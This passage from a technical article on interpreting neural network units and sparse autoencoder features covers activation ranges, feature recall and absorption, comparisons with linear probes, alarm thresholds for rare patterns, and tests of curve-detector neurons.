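Part of this change would happen even for a unit that detects nothing. A unit that fires at random on 0.5% of the pixels has an IoU of about 0.005 with an average colour. If its threshold is lowered until it fires at random on half of the pixels, the IoU rises to 0.08, twice Network Dissection's cutoff. Its IoU with a rare object barely rises.

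La Rosa and colleagues reject this explanation because colours and objects have similar average areas. But if they mean the area within an image, that is the wrong comparison, because IoU adds up pixels over the whole dataset, and one of 11 colours appears in far more images than one of several hundred objects. Their better evidence is that equally large ranges at the top and bottom of the activations produce different kinds of label.

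#### Progressive specialization

In the ResNet, lower activation ranges often have general labels such as "building" or "sky", while higher ranges have labels for more specific objects. La Rosa and colleagues call this "progressive specialization". One unit, for example, responds to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rises. The weaker activations tend to surround the object that produces the strongest ones.

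The label for a unit's middle range may also result from enlarging the coarse activation map, which creates a ring of intermediate values around each peak. If a unit detects only cars, the ring will fall on roads and nearby buildings, so "building" may be the best label for the middle range even though a building without a car would not activate the unit. One could test this by scoring the middle range only on images where the unit never reaches its highest range.

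Other units have labels that seem unrelated, such as unit 368, which responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units and judged that about 85% respond to unrelated patterns somewhere in their full range, though they describe these judgments as subjective. Mu and Andreas found 31% for the highest activations alone. Using five formulas per unit also gives more chances to find a mismatch, and any of the formulas could describe the unit poorly.

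#### Whether the network uses the lower ranges

To test this, La Rosa and colleagues masked the activations in one range at a time and counted how often the network's prediction changed:

| Masked activations | Predictions changed |
|---|---|
| Top 0.5% | 12.9% |
| Range 1 (lowest) | 9.7% |
| Range 2 | 12.9% |
| Range 3 | 12.3% |
| Range 4 | 11.6% |
| Range 5 (highest) | 13.8% |

The lowest range affects predictions even though it is usually "unspecialized", with only a default formula. But it contains far more activations than the top 0.5%, so each one probably matters much less. Measuring how much a range matters relative to its size would also require masking the same number of randomly chosen activations, or the same total amount of activation.

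### Ranges for patterns in language models

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, start from the labels instead. They take texts that belong to known classes, such as news about business, sport, technology or world affairs, and record each neuron's activation on the texts of one class. The neuron's range for that class is

average − 2.5 × standard deviation to average + 2.5 × standard deviation

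If the activations are normally distributed, this range contains 98.8% of them. A neuron can then have one activation range for business and another for sport, so a polysemantic neuron could in principle still identify each topic.

Their example is neuron 1525 in Llama-3.2-3B. Texts with activations near the neuron's average for science and technology were about computer chips. Gemini Pro, a language model, linked texts near the upper edge of the activation range to business and those near the lower edge to world news and sport. This is weak evidence that the topic changes with activation, because Gemini received the class names and the texts' position in the range. The examples at the lower edge also include two clear technology and science stories, one about an IBM supercomputer and one about genetically altered mice.

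#### The tests for normality

Haider and colleagues checked whether a neuron's activations for one class are roughly normally distributed. In Llama, the average skewness, which measures asymmetry, was within 0.01 of zero on all five datasets. The average kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are, was between 3.2 and 4.0, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. On each dataset, at least 91% of neurons also passed a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, meaning that the cumulative distribution of their activations never differed from that of a normal distribution by more than 0.1.

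These tests are fairly easy to pass. An average skewness of zero can result from large positive and negative values that cancel out. The allowed gap is also wide enough for a neuron to pass even if its activations form two distinct groups. If half of a neuron's activations come from one normal distribution and half from another, with averages four standard deviations apart, the largest gap is 0.099. But such a neuron would have a kurtosis of only 1.7, so few neurons probably look like this, given the reported averages.

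#### Normal distributions can still overlap

Even if the activations for every class are perfectly normal, the classes can have exactly the same average. Normality describes the shape of each distribution and gives no information about the distance between them. For two classes with equal standard deviations, the distance has the following effect:

| Distance between averages, in standard deviations | Area the distributions share | Activations of the other class inside this class's range |
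|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 99% |
| 1 | 62% | 93% |
| 2 | 32% | 69% |
| 3 | 13% | 31% |
| 4 | 5% | 7% |
| 5 | 1% | 1% |

The ranges stop overlapping only when the averages are five standard deviations apart. When they are two standard deviations apart, a range for business would also include 69% of the activations for sport, even though the distributions look fairly distinct on a plot.

Haider and colleagues describe the overlap as "minimal" in their summary, but many of the overlaps they measured in Llama were large. They calculated the overlap between each pair of classes from the area under the ROC curve. In the late layers of Llama, only 4% to 27% of the overlaps were below 25%, depending on the dataset, and 24% to 42% were above 75%. The classes were much better separated in the late layers of BERT, where 52% to 86% of the overlaps were below 25%. In GPT-2, the classes overlap heavily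 in the early layers and start to separate around the fifth or sixth layer. Haider and colleagues list as a limitation that ranges cannot completely separate the patterns in a polysemantic neuron.

#### Erasing one class

They also tested whether the ranges help to remove one class from a model without damaging the others. For each target class, they selected the neurons in the layer with the largest average activations, ignoring sign (the top 30% for Llama and the top 50% for GPT-2 and BERT). They then set these neurons to zero, either on every text or only when a neuron's activation was inside its range for the target class.

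In this table, each pair of losses gives the fall in accuracy in percentage points, first with whole neurons set to zero and then with only the range:

| Model and dataset | Overlaps below 25% | Loss on the target class | Loss on other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, encyclopedia topics | 67% | 81 / 78 | 15 / 2 |
| GPT-2, news topics | 23% | 87 / 85 | 16 / 6 |
| GPT-2, emotions | 22% | 74 / 74 | 10 / 4 |
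| Llama, encyclopedia topics | 27% | 99 / 99 | 91 / 66 |
| Llama, news topics | 18% | 93 / 94 | 66 / 48 |
| Llama, emotions | 4% | 80 / 80 | 70 / 59 |

Using ranges instead of whole neurons reduces the damage to other classes, most of all for GPT-2 on encyclopedia topics, where the overlap is smallest. Llama's accuracy on the other encyclopedia topics still falls from 100% to 34%, compared with 9% when whole neurons are set to zero. In BERT, accuracy on other classes hardly changes with either method.

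Intervening on ranges also harms Llama's general text prediction less than intervening on whole neurons. Its perplexity, which is higher when predictions are worse, rises from 7.0 to about 8 with ranges and to about 12 with whole neurons.

The similar losses on the target class follow almost directly from the method, because the range contains nearly all of that class's activations. Zeroing fewer of the other classes' activations would also tend to reduce the damage to those classes, whatever the activations represent. A useful control would zero the target's activations and as many randomly chosen activations from the other classes as the range contains. If this did as much damage as zeroing the range, the damage would depend on how many activations were spared rather than on their values.

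In GPT-2 on news topics, widening the range beyond about 2.4 standard deviations lowered accuracy on the target class only a little further, while accuracy on the other topics started to fall at around 2.7. Haider and colleagues got better results with a softer method that suppresses activations most strongly near the target's average and less towards the edges of the range. This makes sense if the classes overlap mainly at the edges.

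### When to use one threshold or several ranges

One threshold is enough if the pattern's share keeps rising with activation and no other pattern becomes common in any band. The Arabic-script feature seems to behave this way. Its weak activations make the threshold harder to choose, but they don't need a different label.

A unit needs several ranges if a pattern is more common in a middle band than in the bands on both sides. Five ranges give five times as many opportunities to match by chance, so scoring on held-out data matters even more. Each range also needs its own precision and recall. If two patterns' ranges largely overlap, the activation cannot distinguish them, even if their averages differ.

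The network may not use a unit's middle range of activations, even when that range is clear. A single ReLU neuron in the next layer can respond more strongly as the unit's activation rises, or as it falls, but it cannot respond only to middle values. The network would have to combine at least two such neurons to pick out the middle range. It could do this, but showing that it does requires evidence from later layers.

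A unit's weak activations are noise with respect to a pattern if the pattern is no more common among the inputs that produce them than in the whole dataset. Before calling these activations noise altogether, researchers should also check that they match no other pattern better than an untrained network's activations do, and that removing them changes the output no more than removing the same amount of activation at random.

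## Missed cases and the use of sparse features as classifiers

A sparse feature's top examples and weak activations both come from inputs on which it fires, so neither shows the cases it misses. To measure recall, a researcher has to collect inputs that contain the pattern and check what fraction of them activate the feature.

Missed cases matter most when someone wants to use the feature as a classifier. A feature for harmful requests might fire only on harmful requests and still fail to fire on half of them. Its top examples would look just as good as those of a feature that fired on every harmful request.

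### Testing recall with generated text

Nobody has labelled inputs for thousands of different features, so Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, have a language model write them. Their test has four steps:

1. Run the network on 2 million tokens of ordinary text and collect 15 passages that activate the feature. Ten are the strongest, and the other five are a random draw that favours stronger activations. Each passage keeps only ten tokens on either side of the activating token.
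2. Show the passages to GPT-4.1-mini, with the activating tokens marked, and ask for new texts of the same kind that are about as varied as the examples.
3. Run the network on ten of the new texts and record which ones activate the feature.
4. Divide the number of texts that activate it by ten. This is an estimate of recall, which Tian and colleagues call "sensitivity".

GPT-4.1-mini never receives a description of the feature. If it did, a low score could mean either that the feature misses cases or that the description is too broad. With the label "negative contractions", for example, the "can't" feature from earlier would seem to miss texts with "won't". In early trials, adding automatically generated descriptions also made the new texts less likely to activate the feature.

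Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features from a dictionary of about a million for the small language model Gemma 2 2B, and tested the 2,061 that met their conditions. Most had high recall. Of the features tested, 1,347 were readily interpretable, with an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9, but 82 of these (6%) had a recall of 0.5 or less, and 23 (2%) had 0.2 or less. Across all the features tested, the correlation between interpretability and recall was only 0.24, so a feature that is easy to describe can still miss many cases.

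Ten texts give only a rough estimate of any one feature's recall. If all 1,347 features had a true recall of 0.8 and the texts were independent, about 44 features would score 0.5 or less by chance. Chance doesn't explain the 23 lowest scores, because only about 0.1 features would be expected to score 0.2 or less.

The generated texts might also have been poor examples of the pattern. To check this, people compared 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature with passages that did activate it, without knowing which texts had failed. They rated 79% of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the passages and only one "unrelated". For real activating passages, the "indistinguishable" share was 83%. The check covered only features that were easy to interpret.

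Two passages can look the same to a person but differ in a way that affects the feature. The feature then responds to a narrower pattern than the one people see in its examples. For someone who relies on the obvious label, the feature still misses cases that the label covers.

The position of the activating word also affects the result. In about 30% of the generated texts, this word came after five or fewer tokens, and these texts failed more often. Eight readily interpretable features had a recall of zero, and for three of them the word's early position may be the reason.

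#### What the filtering leaves out

The 82 features are 6% of a selected group, so we can't infer from them how common low recall is in the whole dictionary. To be tested, a feature had to fire in at least 15 passages in 2 million tokens, or about once in every 130,000 tokens. This excludes features for rare patterns, which are often the ones people want an alarm for. The feature also had to fire on at least 90% of its own passages after those passages were shortened, which excludes many features that depend on a longer context. The remaining features are probably simpler than average.

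Average recall was 0.92 to 0.94 for dictionaries of about 65,000 features, and 0.85 to 0.87 for dictionaries of about a million. The shortening test complicates this comparison, because it excluded 51% of features from the smaller dictionaries and 79% from the largest. But Tian and colleagues found the same decline when they changed the test's cutoff, and when they weighted the features so that each dictionary had the same mix of common and rare ones. Recall also fell with size in seven types of autoencoder, so the decline is probably real, at least for fairly common features.

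### Feature absorption

A larger dictionary has room for more specific features, which can cause a general feature to miss cases. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues studied this in *A is for Absorption* (2024), using features for the first letter of a word because anyone can check whether a word starts with "s".

One feature in Gemma 2 2B fires on most tokens that start with "s" and has an F1 score of 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short", but a second feature, which responds to variants of that word, does. The second feature's direction contains about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the first feature's does. But its activation on "short" is about five times as strong, so it contributes roughly the same amount of that direction.

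The network uses the "starts with S" part of the "short" feature's direction. When Chanin and colleagues set the "short" feature to zero, the network's preference for "S" over other letters fell sharply. When they first removed the "starts with S" part, setting the feature to zero no longer had a significant effect. So the network still represents that "short" starts with "s", but the autoencoder assigns this information to the "short" feature. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

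#### Why the sparsity penalty rewards it

Suppose a layer represents "starts with S" and "short" as two perpendicular directions, each of length 1. For the word "sand" only the first is present, and for "short" both are. An autoencoder with one feature for each can reconstruct both words perfectly in two ways:

| | S feature on "sand" | S feature on "short" | "short" feature on "short" | Total activation on "short" |
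|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Full absorption | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With full absorption, the "short" feature adds both its own direction and the S feature's direction to the reconstruction, so the S feature isn't needed. Training penalises total activation, so absorption lowers the penalty.

Chanin and colleagues prove this for every degree of absorption, δ, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). The "short" feature adds its own direction plus δ times the S direction. The S feature subtracts δ times the "short" direction from what it reads, so its activation on "short" is 1 − δ. The reconstruction is perfect for any δ, and the average penalty is

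penalty = (share of inputs with both patterns) × (2 − δ) + (share with only the general pattern)

If 5% of inputs have both patterns and 20% have only the general one, the penalty falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption. Increasing δ lowers the penalty without raising the rest of the loss, so training pushes δ towards 1.

The proof allows the "short" feature's direction to grow longer than 1. If the autoencoder fixes every direction's length at 1, the feature needs an activation of √2 (about 1.41), which is still less than the total of 2 without absorption. Other forms of sparsity limit also favour absorption. A penalty on the number of active features is lower because one feature fires instead of two, and in a TopK autoencoder, absorption frees one of the k places for another feature.

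At these frequencies, full absorption leaves the S feature with 100% precision and 80% recall, so all its top examples are correct. The cases it misses are the ones that have a feature of their own. Similarly, a feature for weapons could fail to activate on exactly those weapons that are common enough in the training text to have their own features.

In an experiment with four artificial patterns, Chanin and colleagues found no absorption when the patterns were independent. When one pattern occurred only together with another, absorption appeared. It became partial when the strength of the general pattern varied:

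| Strength of the general pattern | Specific pattern | Activation of the general feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | Absent | 1.00 |
| 1.00 | Present | 0.22 |
| 0.90 | Present | 0.12 |
| 0.75 | Present | 0.00 |

An activation threshold of 0.5 would miss all three cases where the specific pattern is present. Lowering it to 0.1 would recover two of them, but no threshold above zero would recover the third. Weak activations that look like noise may therefore be partly absorbed cases of the right pattern.

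#### Finding absorption in a real model

To find absorbed cases, Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict a token's first letter from the whole layer. They then looked at tokens that the probe classified correctly but the letter's main features missed. They counted a token as absorbed if one other feature had by far the largest effect on the network's answer and pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction.

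Absorption appeared in every autoencoder tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. It was more common in dictionaries that were larger or had fewer active features per token. The count of cases is probably too low, because it leaves out tokens where several features share the absorbed direction and tokens where the main feature still fires weakly. The method also stops working after layer 17, because by then the network has copied the first letter to a later token.

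Absorption differs from feature splitting, in which two or more features divide a pattern in a way that is easy to describe. For example, one dictionary has separate features for lowercase and uppercase "L", and combining the two recovers most of the missing recall. With absorption, a researcher might need to add a feature for every missed word.

### Precision and recall against known truth

In a real language model, a miss could always mean that the label was wrong. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso avoided this problem by using artificial data with 16,384 known features, 10,880 of which belong to trees where a specific feature can be active only if a more general one is. They trained autoencoders with 4,096 features on these data and scored each sparse feature as a detector of the true feature with the most similar direction.

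The best type of autoencoder reached an average F1 of about 0.88. A single feature with that score could have precision and recall of 88% each, or 100% on one and 79% on the other. The first-letter features in Gemma, like these artificial ones, have higher recall and lower precision when more features are active per input.

The best results came from Matryoshka autoencoders. The first 128 features have to reconstruct the input by themselves, then the first 512, and so on up to the full dictionary. This encourages the autoencoder to put general features first. It may also discourage absorption, because the small sets reconstruct the input worse when a general feature fails to activate. However, Tian and colleagues found that the recall of Matryoshka autoencoders also falls as the dictionary grows.

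Matryoshka autoencoders reconstructed the inputs relatively poorly. Matching-pursuit autoencoders, which choose active features one at a time, reconstructed them best but had poor F1 scores. A low reconstruction error is therefore not evidence that the features are good detectors.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained linear probes on the true labels. The probes averaged 98.0% precision, 96.8% recall and an F1 of 0.974, so a single direction can detect most of these features almost perfectly. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because each had a threshold tuned for the best F1, while the sparse features counted as firing at any activation above zero. The probes also covered only the 4,096 most common true features. Tuning a threshold for each sparse feature would show how much of the difference remains.

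### Sparse features and linear probes on real tasks

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) report the largest comparison on real text covered here. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. For each task, they recorded the activations of Gemma-2-9B on the last token of each text. The sparse classifiers used the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. The alternatives included logistic regression on the layer's own dimensions and four other standard methods.

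The comparison simulates choosing a method without seeing the test data. For each task, Kantamneni and colleagues picked the method with the highest ROC area on validation data and measured it on separate test data, once with the sparse classifiers among the options and once without them. With up to 1,024 training examples, a sparse classifier had the highest validation ROC area in 14 of the 113 tasks, but the average test result was slightly lower than when the sparse classifiers were excluded.

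Sparse features gave no meaningful average improvement when the training data had very few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. The researchers had expected them to help more when data were poor, because a few meaningful features should be harder to overfit than thousands of dimensions. They also compared eight types of autoencoder released between 2023 and 2024. The newer ones did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

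These results are less informative about alarms for rare patterns, because the smaller class always made up at least 5% of the examples and the area under the ROC curve is insensitive to false alarms when the pattern is rare.

#### Stronger and weaker baselines

An earlier result from Anthropic was more favourable. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, 2024) found that sparse features slightly outperformed the baselines on a single dataset. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues asked readers to treat the note like preliminary experiments shared at a lab meeting.

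The choice of baseline may explain part of the difference. Bricken and colleagues took the maximum activation over all the tokens in a text, both for each feature and for each dimension of the layer. A maximum makes more sense for a sparse feature, which may fire on one relevant word, than for a single dimension, which usually has no meaning of its own. Kantamneni and colleagues found that it works poorly for single dimensions.

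They repeated the comparison on 60 tasks. Sparse classifiers had beaten the probes 2.2% of the time when both used only the last token. When the sparse classifiers used the maximum over all tokens and the probes still used only the last one, the sparse classifiers won 19.6% of the time. This fell to 8.7% when the probes could also use every token, with learned weights that favored the more relevant ones. More than half of the sparse classifiers' wins in the unequal comparison therefore came from using more of the text than the probes did.

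#### What the best single feature responds to

Kantamneni and colleagues also looked at the single feature that best predicted the answer to each task. Some of these features have little to do with the task:

| Task | ROC area | What the feature responds to, or its automatic description |
|---|---|---|
| Is it about Italy? | 0.989 | "names of researchers and scientific authors" |
| Did an AI system write the text? | 0.82 | Mostly full stops and other punctuation |
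| Did the headline appear during Obama's presidency? | 0.782 | "strings of numbers, often with mathematical notations" |

For Italy, the automatic description is probably wrong, because a feature for scientific authors would be unlikely to separate the classes so well. For AI-written text, the description is right but the dataset is flawed. The AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space, so a punctuation feature predicted the label without detecting anything about AI writing.

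An ordinary probe can make the same mistake. When Kantamneni and colleagues ran the probe for AI-written text on other text, it was most active on punctuation. This kind of problem is easier to notice with sparse features, because public websites already list examples of what activates them.

A single feature can also be useful when the labels are unreliable. One dataset labels English sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, and the best feature for it, with an ROC area of 0.76, appeared to fire on ungrammatical ones. Many of its apparent false alarms were on sentences that really were ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the dataset's labels. On these disputed sentences, the feature matched the vote more often than the probe did. Over all sentences the two were about equally accurate, so the feature must have done worse on the undisputed ones. This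 pattern is to be expected because the probe had learned from the dataset's labels, including the mistakes.

#### A feature that doesn't recognise French

Another feature detects the phrase "living room". Its ROC area was 0.99 on English sentences but fell to 0.64 when Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test sentences into French. They also tested the phrase by itself in 15 other languages. The feature responded more weakly to every translation than to the English phrase, and it did not respond to the French one at all.

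If the feature never fires on sentences without the phrase, an ROC area of 0.99 corresponds to a recall of 98%, and 0.64 to a recall of 28%. Its precision could be perfect in both languages. "Living room in English" would have been a better label, but English examples alone would not have shown this. In eight tests with altered text, sparse classifiers often performed worse than logistic regression on the whole layer.

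Sparse features are attractive as classifiers because the autoencoder learns them without labels. But choosing the right feature for a pattern and measuring its recall still takes labelled examples, which can also be used to train a probe. Sparse features have a clearer advantage when nobody yet knows which patterns to look for.

### Using labels to choose or train features

Two papers from 2026 use labels to make sparse features more useful. The first, *Steering LLMs?* by Jørgensen and Hansen, responds to *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark on which simple methods outperformed sparse autoencoders at steering (changing a model's output by changing its activations). Jørgensen and Hansen use labelled data to select and name the features. With this change, sparse autoencoders came close to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to the model.

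This suggests that poor selection or labelling of features caused part of the earlier failure. It doesn't change the result of the comparison with probes, because Jørgensen and Hansen measured steering, and a feature can change the output in the intended way and still miss many inputs that contain its pattern.

The second paper, *ClasSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026), uses class labels to train an autoencoder on image representations, together with a table that links features to classes. An image's score for a class is the share of its selected features that are linked to that class, and training raises this score for the correct class. The highest-scoring class is then the prediction, so the autoencoder needs no separate classifier.

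A group of features may classify images well even if each feature has low recall, missing most of the class. Stępień and colleagues give an example in which a class has 40 features, of which any image uses eight. An image gets the full score if all eight belong to its class, even though the other 32 are silent. The researchers chose this rule because otherwise every image would have to activate all the features of its class.

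### Setting an alarm for a rare pattern

People who monitor a language model often care about patterns that rarely occur. Suppose a pattern occurs in 1 of every 10,000 inputs, and a feature detects it with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. In a million inputs, the feature detects 90 of the 100 cases but also fires on about 1,000 of the 999,900 other inputs. Only 90 of its roughly 1,090 alarms are correct, a precision of about 8%.

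Better recall would barely help. Even if the feature caught all 100 cases, precision would rise only to 9%. The false-positive rate matters far more:

| False-positive rate | False alarms per million inputs | Precision at 90% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 90% |

If the 0.1% applies to whole texts of 500 tokens, each token can have only about a 0.0002% chance of a false firing.

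If people know how harmful each kind of error is, the likelihood-ratio rule gives the best threshold. Often they know only how many alarms they have time to review. If they can review 200 per million inputs, they can count the top 0.02% of activations as firings, which limits precision to at most 50% here. They also need a separate set of positive cases to measure recall at that threshold.

Small test sets can't confirm a low false-positive rate. If a detector gives ten false alarms on 10,000 inputs, its actual rate could be from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Even if it gives none, the rate could be as high as about 0.03%, or 300 false alarms per million inputs, and precision would then be only 23%. To measure rates as low as 0.001%, people also have to read each test input that makes the detector fire, because real cases may outnumber false alarms even in ordinary data.

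A second check can improve precision with a reasonable amount of computation, because it only processes the inputs that the feature flags. Suppose a language model reads the 1,090 flagged inputs and accepts 95% of the real cases and 1% of the false alarms. About 86 real cases and 10 false alarms remain, so precision is about 90% and recall about 86%. This works only if the second check doesn't make the same mistakes as the feature, and it can't recover the ten cases that the feature missed.

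Adding more features recovers missed cases, including absorbed ones, but also adds false alarms. Ten extra features, each with a false-positive rate of 0.01%, could double the 1,000 false alarms in the example.

### Rechecking the threshold when the data change

A threshold chosen on last year's inputs may be wrong for this year's. The number of alarms is the easiest thing to monitor, but it doesn't show what has changed:

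| Change | Alarms per million inputs | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,090 | 8% | 90% |
| The pattern becomes ten times as common | 1,899 | 47% | 90% |
| The false-positive rate rises to 0.18% | 1,890 | 5% | 90% |
| Recall falls to 20% | 1,020 | 2% | 20% |

The second and third rows have almost the same number of alarms, but the alarm has become more reliable in one and less reliable in the other. Reading a random sample of 100 alarms would easily distinguish 47% from 5%.

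The failure in the last row is the most dangerous, because the feature now misses 80 of the 100 cases but the number of alarms has fallen by only 6%. An ordinary change in the inputs could also cause a fall of that size. The "living room" feature would have a problem like this if its inputs changed from English to French.

The only direct test for lost recall is to run new positive cases through the network. These should match the new inputs in language, length and style, since old cases would give the old result. Generating texts is a quick way to get them, although generated texts may be easier to detect than real ones. The test also needs enough cases for a precise estimate. If the feature fires on 90 of 100, its true recall is probably between 83% and 94%.

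How to adjust the threshold depends on what has changed. If only the base rate has changed, the likelihood-ratio rule gives the new threshold. If false alarms have increased, a higher threshold may remove them, but recall then needs to be measured again. If positive cases still activate the feature, but more weakly than before, a lower threshold may restore recall.

No threshold can catch cases where the activation is exactly zero. Detecting them requires another feature or a probe trained on examples from the new data. If someone retrains the language model or the autoencoder, the old threshold no longer applies, because the new dictionary may not contain the same feature or may scale its activations differently.

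## Testing the mechanism

In the dataset of AI-written texts, a feature for full stops predicted the label because the AI texts usually ended with one. A unit can get a high score on any measure computed on natural data by responding to something that merely accompanies the pattern.

Suppose unit A responds to lamps and unit B responds to warm light (the activations are invented):

| Image | Unit A | Unit B |
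|---|---|---|
| Lit lamp | 8 | 8 |
| Unlit lamp | 7 | 1 |
| Sunset | 1 | 7 |
| Neither lamp nor warm light | 0 | 0 |

A probe dataset of 1,000 photographs includes 48 of lit lamps, two of unlit lamps and three of sunsets. At an activation threshold of 4, unit A fires on all 50 lamp photographs and no others. Unit B has a precision of 94% and a recall of 96%, so it would also count as a lamp detector by almost any standard.

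Three further tests can tell the two units apart. Researchers can make inputs that vary one property at a time, read the weights that produce the activation, or ablate the unit. Ablation usually comes last because its result is hard to interpret until researchers know what the unit responds to.

| Test | Result for a lamp detector | Result for a warm-light detector |
|---|---|---|
| Made inputs | Fires on unlit lamps but not on sunsets | Fires on sunsets but not on unlit lamps |
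| Weights | Large positive weights from units for shades and stands | Large positive weights from units for yellow and orange |
| Ablation | If the network uses the unit, its output changes for lit and unlit lamps | If the network uses the unit, its output changes for lit lamps and sunsets |

### Made inputs

The most thorough study of this kind covers ten neurons in one layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) claim in *Curve Detectors* that each neuron detects curves in a particular orientation. They did most of the detailed work on one neuron, 3b:379. Many of the photographs that activate it most strongly show clocks, so a researcher who looked only at those might have named it a clock detector.

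Cammarata and colleagues drew artificial curves and varied their orientation and radius. Some activated the neuron by up to 24 standard deviations more than the average dataset image. A clock detector would not be expected to respond so strongly to a bare arc.

The neuron responded to curves with a wide range of radii but only a limited range of orientations. The range of orientations was wider for tightly curved lines, which makes sense because a tight curve contains more orientations, and a full circle contains all of them. Changing the colour or brightness, or filling in the shape, made little difference to the response.

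The neuron also responded weakly to straight edges in the right orientation, so it might have been detecting any shape with that orientation. To check this, Cammarata and colleagues drew angles made of two straight lines. The neuron responded when either line matched part of its preferred curve, and most strongly when both did. They then rounded the corner in steps, and the strongest response rose with each step. This is good evidence that the neuron responds to curvature as well as orientation.

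Barely visible changes in the drawings' orientation or radius sometimes changed the activation by several standard deviations, so testing only a few hand-picked drawings could give a misleading result.

#### Human labels by activation level

A strong response to drawings doesn't prove that curves cause the neuron's firing on photographs. Cammarata therefore labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. He had sampled the same number of images from each band of activation, including negative values, which the neuron has before its ReLU sets them to zero. Images across this range typically looked like this:

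| Activation before the ReLU | Typical image |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | A curve in the preferred orientation |
| Weakly positive | An imperfect curve, such as one that is too flat or slightly rotated |
| Near zero | A straight line, no arc, or a curve about 45 degrees off |
| Strongly negative | A curve more than 45 degrees off |

The order fits the claim well, and a clock detector would not be expected to respond negatively to rotated curves. But the neuron fires on about 11% of cases, and strongly on only a tiny fraction of them. When Cammarata and colleagues weighted the activation bands by how common they are, most of the images labelled as curves fell where the neuron fired weakly or not at all. They didn't publish a precision-recall curve because labelling errors among these common, weak cases would dominate the recall.

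Cammarata and colleagues also multiplied each activation level by its frequency, and found that curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's total activation. They attribute the rest to noisy images and to labelling errors, because visualisations of what had excited the neuron often revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. In these cases, they call the neuron "a superhuman curve detector".

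That explanation may be right, but these visualisations are weak evidence for it. They are built from the earlier neurons that excited 3b:379, which mostly detect lines and simpler curves, so even an accidental firing might produce something that looks like a curve. A better check would be to mix the original images with images on which the neuron did not fire, and have several people look for faint curves in them.

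#### The whole family

Cammarata and colleagues next rotated photographs that activated one of the neurons and recorded the responses of all ten. As one neuron stopped firing, the neuron for the next orientation started. Together the ten cover the full circle except for two large gaps, which neurons for pairs of curves help to fill. If the ten neurons divided the orientations equally, each would detect only about 10% of all curves, so an accurate label for a neuron has to include its orientation.

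*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers and found additional curve features, which cover more orientations. In *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), Fel, Jacobs and colleagues trained an autoencoder whose basic item is a block of several directions instead of one. A single block stayed active for curves in every orientation, and the position within the block encoded the orientation.

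Fel and colleagues conclude that the network has one continuous representation of curves, and that ordinary autoencoders break it into pieces. This is convincing for the sparse features, since an ordinary autoencoder has to use a separate feature for each range of orientations. It is less convincing for the neurons, because the network's own training produced ten of them with different preferred orientations, and each neuron's output passes through its own ReLU before reaching the next layer.

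Synthetic inputs can also mislead if there are no photographs to check them against. Neuron 4a:406, in the next layer, responded to drawings of upward-facing curves and, confusingly, to curves at two other angles. Photographs showed that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. Cammarata and colleagues therefore think "tilted 3D circle" is a better label than "curve".

#### Shapes from monkey experiments

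Researchers can also reuse artificial inputs from animal experiments. In *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018) tested AlexNet with 362 images that physiologists had used to study V4, a middle stage of the monkey visual system. The images show 51 simple shapes, most in several rotations. Many V4 neurons respond to a particular curvature at a particular place on a shape's outline, such as a sharp point at the upper left.

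The researchers fitted each of AlexNet's units with a model that physiologists use for these neurons. For a piece of outline with curvature c at angle a from the shape's centre, the model's response is proportional to

exp(−(c − preferred curvature)² / (2 × curvature width²)) × exp(−(a − preferred angle)² / (2 × angle width²))

The response is therefore high only when both the curvature and the angle are close to the preferred values. The fit for one second-layer unit had a correlation of 0.78, about the same as for the best of 109 V4 neurons (0.76). The eight shapes that produced the unit's strongest responses all had a sharp point at the upper left, and none of the eight that produced its weakest responses did.

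In an untrained AlexNet, only 14% of units had a correlation above 0.5 with the model's predictions, and none matched the best trained units. When Pospisil and colleagues shuffled each unit's responses among the shapes, 99% of the correlations fell below 0.07. The model's good fit is therefore not just a result of its flexibility or of the network's architecture.

A correlation of 0.78 leaves about 39% of the variation in the unit's responses unexplained, and the fit applies only to shapes in the centre of the unit's field of view. Moving the shapes is a harder test, because a unit that detects sharp points should keep its preferences wherever the shape appears. One V4 neuron's responses before and after a small shift had a correlation of 0.97. Units in AlexNet's second layer, including the well-fitted one, usually kept responding after a shift, but their preferences among the shapes changed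 quickly as the shapes moved. The label "sharp point at the upper left" is therefore too simple for the well-fitted unit.

Other units in the network kept their preferences, and Pospisil and colleagues report that many come close to good V4 neurons on both tests. However, according to a reviewers' summary of *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, the best natural images activate the well-fitted units more than the shapes do. From the sixth layer on, responses to shapes span only a third to a half of the range of responses to photographs. Deep units may respond to outlines, but they probably also respond to features that these simple shapes lack.

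### Reading the weights

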